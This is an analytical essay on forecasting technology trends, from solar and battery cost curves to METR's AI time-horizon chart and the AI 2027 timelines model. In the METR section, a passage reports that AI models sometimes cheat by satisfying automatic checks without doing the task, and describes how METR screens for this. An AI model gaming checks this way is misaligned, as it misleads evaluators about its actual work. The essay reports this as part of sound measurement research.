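Forecasts that extend the growth of solar power can also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as an illustration and warned that production deviates from exponential growth more than cost does. At that rate, solar output would have risen about 49-fold between 2013 and 2024, but it rose about 16-fold. Solar supplied roughly 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a much smaller share of all energy.

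The IEA scenario that Farmer and Lafond used for comparison still looks too low. It assumed strong growth in renewables and had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Evans and Viisainen (2024) reported in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the IEA by then expected solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and become the largest source of electricity by 2033.

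### The IEA's reply

The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, according to a critic's summary of its position in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). A scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions, such as governments carrying out their announced policies. If governments subsidise solar power more generously than assumed, the scenario's numbers will be too low even if the reasoning was sound.

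This distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts erred in the same direction for so long. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth. The same review, which covered the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the problem was specific to fast-growing technologies.

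The IEA also publishes shorter-term figures that it does call forecasts, and it has repeatedly raised them. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reported a 25% increase in the IEA's growth forecast for wind and solar. Another Carbon Brief analysis, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, reported an even larger increase the following year.

### Why costs fell faster than the models projected

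Forecasters overestimated solar costs for much the same reason that they underestimated installations. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced these projections with the kind of models that inform international climate policy.

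| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 65% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Extending the long-run trend would have put the 2020 cost of solar at about 1.8 times its actual level, and the average projection put it at 3.9 times.

Many of these models limit how quickly solar power can spread, or set a floor below which its cost can't fall. Modellers add these limits because lower costs lead to more installations, which lower costs further, so a model without limits may project solar farms being built faster than is possible in reality. But the modellers had little evidence for where to set the limits, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

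The cost of solar panels follows an experience curve, falling by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated a learning rate of 23% for panels and cited an average of 20.2% from earlier studies. Cumulative production in the paper's data grew about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall per doubling meant a fall of about 11% a year.

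Lithium-ion batteries have a similar learning rate. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2021 that battery cells had become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative market size. A battery pack cost about $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than a tenth of its price in 2010.

If the world kept adding 600 gigawatts of solar capacity a year to the roughly 2,200 it had at the end of 2024, the next doubling would take almost four years and the one after that more than seven. With a 23% learning rate, costs would fall about 7% a year during the first doubling and about 3.5% a year during the second. An outlook that wrongly assumes flat installations is therefore likely to get costs wrong as well.

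Panels and battery cells suit an experience curve because factories make millions of nearly identical units. Engineers can try a small change on one production line, measure the result quickly and copy the change to the other lines. A nuclear power station takes years to build, and the next one often has a different design, site or regulator. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled while solar panels became thousands of times cheaper.

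*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* summarizes research linking faster cost declines to simple designs that need little customization. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that small units also spread faster because each purchase is a smaller risk. Still, learning rates vary widely. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of transistors fell about 44% with each doubling of cumulative production, while that of Danish wind turbines fell only about 5%.

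### Testing forecasts on 53 technologies

One successful extrapolation could be luck, so Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. They started with cost records for 66, ranging from transistors and industrial chemicals to beer, and kept those whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They used hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data. For each technology, they used six consecutive years of costs to forecast each following year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They then moved the starting point forward one year at a time and repeated the process, making 6,391 forecasts in all.

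Their model describes the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and K is 0.15. Shocks last in this model, unlike in a straight-line fit. If a new process makes panels unusually cheap one year, the forecast starts from the new price and doesn't return to the old line. To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond calculated the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it from the latest cost.

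The basic formula for the standard deviation of the forecast error after t years, measured in logarithms, is

K × √(t + t²/m).

The formula combines two sources of error. The variances of independent random shocks add up, so t years of shocks contribute K²t to the forecast's variance. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only m yearly changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. The effect of an error in the drift grows in proportion to t, so it contributes K²t²/m.

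For a ten-year forecast of solar panel costs based on 33 yearly changes, the standard deviation in logarithms is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. That corresponds to a factor of about 1.7, so the actual cost could easily be 1.7 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 1.7. With only five yearly changes, the standard deviation is 0.15 × √30, or 0.82, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3.

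The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to follow another good year, so shocks cancel out less often. They added a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. In the formula for the standard deviation, this replaces t + t²/m with

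[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

They found that θ = 0.63 fitted best. The table shows one standard deviation for a ten-year forecast with K = 0.15.

| Yearly changes used | Basic formula | With autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |
| 5 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 2.9 |

The correction is only approximate for short records. The figures for five changes are also too low in practice, because K is hard to estimate from so little data. Allowing for this doubles the expected squared error.

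With the correction, the errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the model predicted, all the way to 20 years. This agreement is less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors, and the average θ they measured in the individual technologies was only about 0.25. Even so, a single value of θ fit the errors at 20 different distances. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

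Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 onwards. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2024, their formula gives a middle estimate of 27 cents a watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.28. Wholesale panels sold for around 10 cents a watt late that year, or about 8 cents in 2013 money, which is near the bottom of the range. The price was that low partly because manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

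### What this means for short records

In the basic formula, t²/m exceeds t once the forecast horizon, t, is longer than the period covered by the data, m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope of the trend contributes more to forecast error than all future shocks combined. Many measurements of AI progress go back only a few years, so this applies to forecasts that extend them by more than a few years.

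Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For DNA sequencing, K was 0.83, so the basic formula gives even a five-year forecast based on its 12 yearly changes a standard deviation of about a factor of nine.

Milestone dates are less uncertain than levels, however, because a fast trend makes up a shortfall quickly. Sequencing costs were falling so fast that a ninefold error would have moved a milestone's date by only about two and a half years. If an AI trend had five years of changes and the same typical ratio of noise to speed, the date of a milestone five years away would have a standard deviation of about two and a half years by the basic formula, or three with autocorrelation.

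These figures are probably too optimistic for AI. Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of making a unit of something, while AI forecasters often extrapolate scores on tests whose relation to useful work is uncertain. The formula also doesn't allow for a lasting change in the trend, such as the end of rapid growth in spending.

### Which law forecasts best

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. One was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and another was Wright's law, the experience curve. The others used annual production, a one-year delay, or combinations of several factors.

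Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The most complicated formulas fitted past data well but gave less accurate forecasts. One that combined Moore's and Wright's laws did so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially too, so the data can't show whether time or experience is responsible. The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes.

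In their later test on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues also found Wright's law only slightly better, even though they based its forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. They also warned that, as with DNA sequencing, lower costs may increase production rather than the other way round.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared both laws' forecasts with experts' predictions of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The laws' middle estimates were closer to the actual cost for five of the six, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology. The comparison covered at most ten years, during which clean energy had unusually strong political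 support, so it doesn't show that trend forecasts normally underestimate progress.

Experts have also misjudged the cost of wind power. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power became so much cheaper after a 2015 survey that experts' cost forecasts were half as high when researchers repeated the survey in 2020. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are also often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside their stated ranges too often.

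### The technologies missing from the data

These tests probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They decided which to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster halfway through that record would not have had.

The original 66 were not a random sample either. Much of the data came from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to plot one for a technology that has been getting cheaper. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which excluded products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably has "a strong sample bias".

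Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. One of their examples is carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power once grew about as fast as solar power has recently, and Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecaster in 1980 who extrapolated its output would have been far too optimistic.

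Data on technologies that kept improving therefore suggests that if a technology has become steadily cheaper for decades, its cost will probably keep falling at a similar rate for a while. It is much weaker evidence of how often a technology that improves for five years keeps improving for twenty. This matters for AI because people began to collect data on its progress largely after that progress had become impressive.

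### Solar power for AI data centres

Cheap solar panels and batteries could ease the shortage of electricity for AI data centres. The panels the world installs in one year produce an average of about 80 gigawatts over day and night. That is several times the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected for the largest training runs of 2030.

The difficulty is supplying that power at a single site at all hours. In a sunny desert, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering about 80 square kilometres. It would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through the night, and extra panels or a backup supply for winter and cloudy weather. At $108 per kilowatt-hour, the battery packs alone would cost about $1.7 billion.

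Such a data centre costs around $38 billion, so its owner can afford this. For the same reason, cheaper solar power would not save the owner much. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly uses about $530 million of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the building and its chips last five years, they cost $7.6 billion a year, so free electricity would cut the total annual cost by only about 6%.

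The greater advantage of solar is speed, because developers can build a solar farm in a year or two, while buyers of large gas turbines may wait several years for delivery. A site that supplies most of its own power may also avoid a long wait for a grid connection. This could keep training compute growing for longer, but AI developers would still have to pay for the chips and wait for factories to make them.

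## The length of tasks AI can do

The most influential chart of AI's own progress goes back only to 2019. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, usually the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Unlike an ordinary test score, which stops at 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it can show exponential growth for longer. But METR needs ever longer tasks to measure it.

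### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If a task has no usable time, a researcher estimates its length. The tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours.

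Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

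Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chances of success also vary from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

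The table shows some of the leading models. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
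| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which switched to a larger set of tasks in January. They predate a statistical correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. They are also imprecise. The 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

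| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Forecasts based on the fastest and slowest of these rates differ 23-fold after two years. The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new tasks it was 131 days, mainly because the estimated task length fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

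### Few long tasks, and mostly software

One of the original paper's lead authors warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it has only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

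A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon a great deal. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. The formula can also lower the estimate when a model does better. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to nine hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

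Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, and correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers.

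Such errors affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with task length. This could be the case, because METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks but only estimated how long most of the long ones take.

The 50% threshold also makes the models sound more dependable than they are. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR finds similar trends at both success rates, but a model that fails half the time saves labour only if checking its work takes much less work than doing the task. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

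Most of the tasks involve software and have clear instructions and an automatic check for success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends on these tasks but very different horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that models do worse when tasks are messier and when people, instead of an automatic check, judge the whole result.

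Models sometimes cheat by satisfying the automatic check without doing the task. METR uses keywords, language models and human readers to find suspicious attempts, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Any cheating they miss makes the measured time horizon too long. But counting every cheat as a failure could make it too short, since the model might have completed the task without cheating.

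### Harder tests and real research

On 20 November 2026 METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

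One likely reason is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates of how often AI agents succeed on the company's own research tasks.

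| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached on METR's tasks in February. But the horizon's doubling time was about five months, which is between the doubling times of METR's trends since 2019 and since 2023. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month.

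Growth in the time horizon looks much slower at a higher success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate what AI can do in real research by a large and growing margin. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The rough calculation above supports this. It gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though it relies on extending the curve well below two-hour tasks. If it is right, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

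### An S-shaped curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that METR's data show exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so the number of minutes added per year would already have started to fall. METR rejects such curves because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

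The two sides disagree partly because they measure error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared difference between the curve and each horizon, which METR gives in minutes. GPT-4's horizon on the old tasks was 5.4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add 5.4², or 29, to the total error. A curve that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by the same amount, only 3%, would add just as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models.

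METR instead minimises squared differences between logarithms, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. This is a more natural test of exponential growth, which is a claim about ratios, but it makes METR's line score worse when errors are measured in minutes. On that measure, the S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's line, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since the two fits minimise different quantities.

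Later models soon exceeded the curve. An S-shaped curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls around June 2025. Models released around then had horizons of about 100 minutes (94 for o3 and 109 for Grok 4), so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older set of tasks. METR published that figure in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. The 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

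The next models made the case much stronger, even allowing for the change of tasks. The new tasks raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. If they also raised Opus 4.6's by 55%, it would have scored about 460 minutes on the old tasks, more than twice the ceiling. On the same assumption, Mythos Preview would have scored at least 620 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which ability is a product of two parts:

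h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" ability comes from a model's size and training data. "Reasoning" ability comes from further training in working through intermediate steps before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

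This model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, then levels off. Its forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would give only about 230 minutes by February 2026, half the lower estimate for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues presented their curves as an alternative hypothesis, not a firm forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The later results rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes, but growth could still level off at 200 hours.

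### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts Ge and colleagues' curve first in a list of S-shaped curves that people predicted too early. He accepts that every exponential trend ends. He argues that the best way to predict when is to understand what causes the trend, as an epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic from how many people are still susceptible. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

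The rule follows from assuming that people encounter a trend at a random point in its duration. If the trend has lasted t years, it will last at least s more only if those t years are at most t/(t + s) of its total duration. Because the point is random, the chance of this is also t/(t + s). Alexander dates the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it continues for at least two more years is therefore 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%.

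The same formula gives a 42% chance that the trend ends within five years and a 59% chance that it ends within ten. It is therefore more useful for forecasting 2028 than for a forecast that needs another decade of growth. Alexander describes seven years as both the average and the median remaining life, but in this formula it is only the median, and the average is infinite. A version with an average of seven years would give a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years (1 − (7/9)²).

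The result also depends on what counts as the trend. METR's doubling time has been much shorter since 2024, so the trend since 2019 may already have ended and a faster one begun. If the faster trend is about two and a half years old, the rule gives it a 44% chance of changing within two years. Growth could then speed up or slow down, and even if it slowed, horizons might still grow exponentially.

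People don't encounter trends at random, either. METR, for instance, started its series only in 2025 and then filled in the earlier years. If trends attract the most attention near their peak, people will tend to notice them late, and the rule will be too optimistic.

Forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress. They know, for example, that spending on training cannot keep growing 3.6-fold a year for another seven years. Similarly, in 2004, after processor clock speeds had grown rapidly for 33 years, the rule would have given that trend a 6% chance of ending within two years, but engineers who knew that transistors were leaking current had good reason to expect it to end.

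Alexander thinks that people who predict a slowdown should either explain how AI progress works or accept the rule. The demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to last much longer than the rule suggests.

### Whether growth needs new breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues make a better argument than either of their fitted curves. They suggest that larger models and more data drove the early growth, and that reasoning drove it once those gains slowed. If so, growth will continue after reasoning levels off only if there is another advance of the same size. They accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but we can't tell from a curve fitted to past data whether researchers will find the next one in time.

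They back this up with a theorem about k technologies whose effects multiply and whose inflection points are evenly spaced. At first, ability grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. Its growth slows as each technology levels off, and stops after the last one does. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

On a logarithmic scale, the theorem's curve can only bend downwards, so it doesn't explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can explain the faster growth because reasoning starts contributing only when it appears.

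Alexander's own example of airspeed records illustrates the risk. Jets replaced propellers and the record kept climbing, but it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Kurzweil's argument that a new approach always replaces the old one fits the earlier climb but doesn't account for the record stopping there.

Another reason to expect slower growth is that developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January update, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecasts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of the budget and its share grew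 tenfold a year, it would use the whole budget after two years. Threefold growth would still be exponential, and the analysis still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

### A scale on which progress is steady

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. It assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, which lets it compare models that took different tests. The best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI puts growth since 2024 at about 14 or 15 points a year.

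The index therefore rose in a roughly straight line while METR's horizon grew exponentially. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled almost six times, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is about four points per doubling, so a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every 100 days, which is within METR's range of estimates.

The two results are compatible because an index score behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. In METR's formula, success depends on the ratio of task length to horizon, and therefore on the difference between their logarithms. The index uses differences directly. The choice of scale thus partly determines whether AI progress is "exponential" and when an inflection point occurs.

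Small improvements in accuracy can also produce large gains in task length, as research cited by Ge and colleagues shows. If one wrong step makes a task fail, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point multiplies the task length by ten. An economic forecast needs an estimate of how much more the model's work is worth, which these figures don't measure.

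Converting between the scales is also risky beyond the range of the data. At four points per doubling, GPT-6 Astra's score implies a horizon of more than 50 hours, far longer than any task in METR's January set. Naam objects to such extrapolations, and the 2.2-hour estimate from OpenAI's real research tasks supports his objection.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent rate.

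Progress seems to be speeding up at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If each doubling of the horizon still took the same number of index points, the doubling time would roughly halve.

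The public cannot verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

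The estimate of 1.9 includes models that Anthropic has not released. Among released models, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, in line with the trend since 2024.

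## AI 2027 and other dated forecasts

A forecaster can turn METR's trend into a date with a short calculation. If the best models have a time horizon of H₀ and the horizon doubles every T months, it reaches H after

T × log₂(H/H₀)

months. A common target is a working month, or 167 hours if people work 2,000 hours a year. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

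| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.7 | 23 months (February 2028) | 40 months (July 2029) |

The four dates span more than two years, although they are for the same model and target. The dates in the first row may be too late because 16 hours is a lower bound.

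Nobody knows whether a working month is long enough. Choosing a working year instead adds 3.6 doublings, or another 14 to 25 months.

The test tasks may also be easier than real jobs. If the horizon starts at roughly 2.2 hours, as on OpenAI's own research tasks, and doubles every five months, it would reach a working month only around May 2029. Using data from Google, Naam also finds a gap between benchmarks and real work.

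Finally, the doubling time could shorten if AI takes over more of AI research, or lengthen if spending on training grows more slowly.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published in April 2025. In the story, a leading company automates coding early in 2027. Its AI systems then speed up research so much that by the end of that year they become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at almost all intellectual work.

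In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained why they thought 2027 was plausible by estimating when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It uses a typical doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months on METR's tasks, while Lifland estimated ten working years, largely because he thought real work was harder than the tests.

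They gave a 40 to 45% chance to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. The table shows how long each version takes with their middle estimates.

| Growth | To 1.5 working months | To 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

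With steady doubling, Lifland's stricter requirement adds more than two years. With shrinking doublings, it adds less than eight months.

The full model also allowed time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and assumed AI would speed up research in the meantime. Mainly because of this speedup, Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than either of his figures in the table. He put more weight on a second method, which estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of research tasks and added time for the remaining differences between those tasks and real work. Its median was December 2028.

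After considering what both methods left out, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028. Three professional forecasters gave a combined median of 2033. The scenario's year was one that Lifland and Jurkovic considered among the most likely, but it was earlier than all three medians.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model. METR's chart had only 11 data points, too few to identify the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves that matched the points about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

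Lifland and Jurkovic had also chosen the 10% figure in advance, and at first they didn't vary it in their simulations. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, making each doubling 5% shorter than the last gives 51 months, and making it 15% shorter gives 28 months.

titotal's most striking objection was that the starting horizon hardly matters. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would therefore delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only about eight months.

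Lifland and his colleagues argued in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Under their rule, a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This removes the absurd result, but the forecast still depends heavily on the 10% figure.

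They also defended faster-than-exponential growth, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. They added that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

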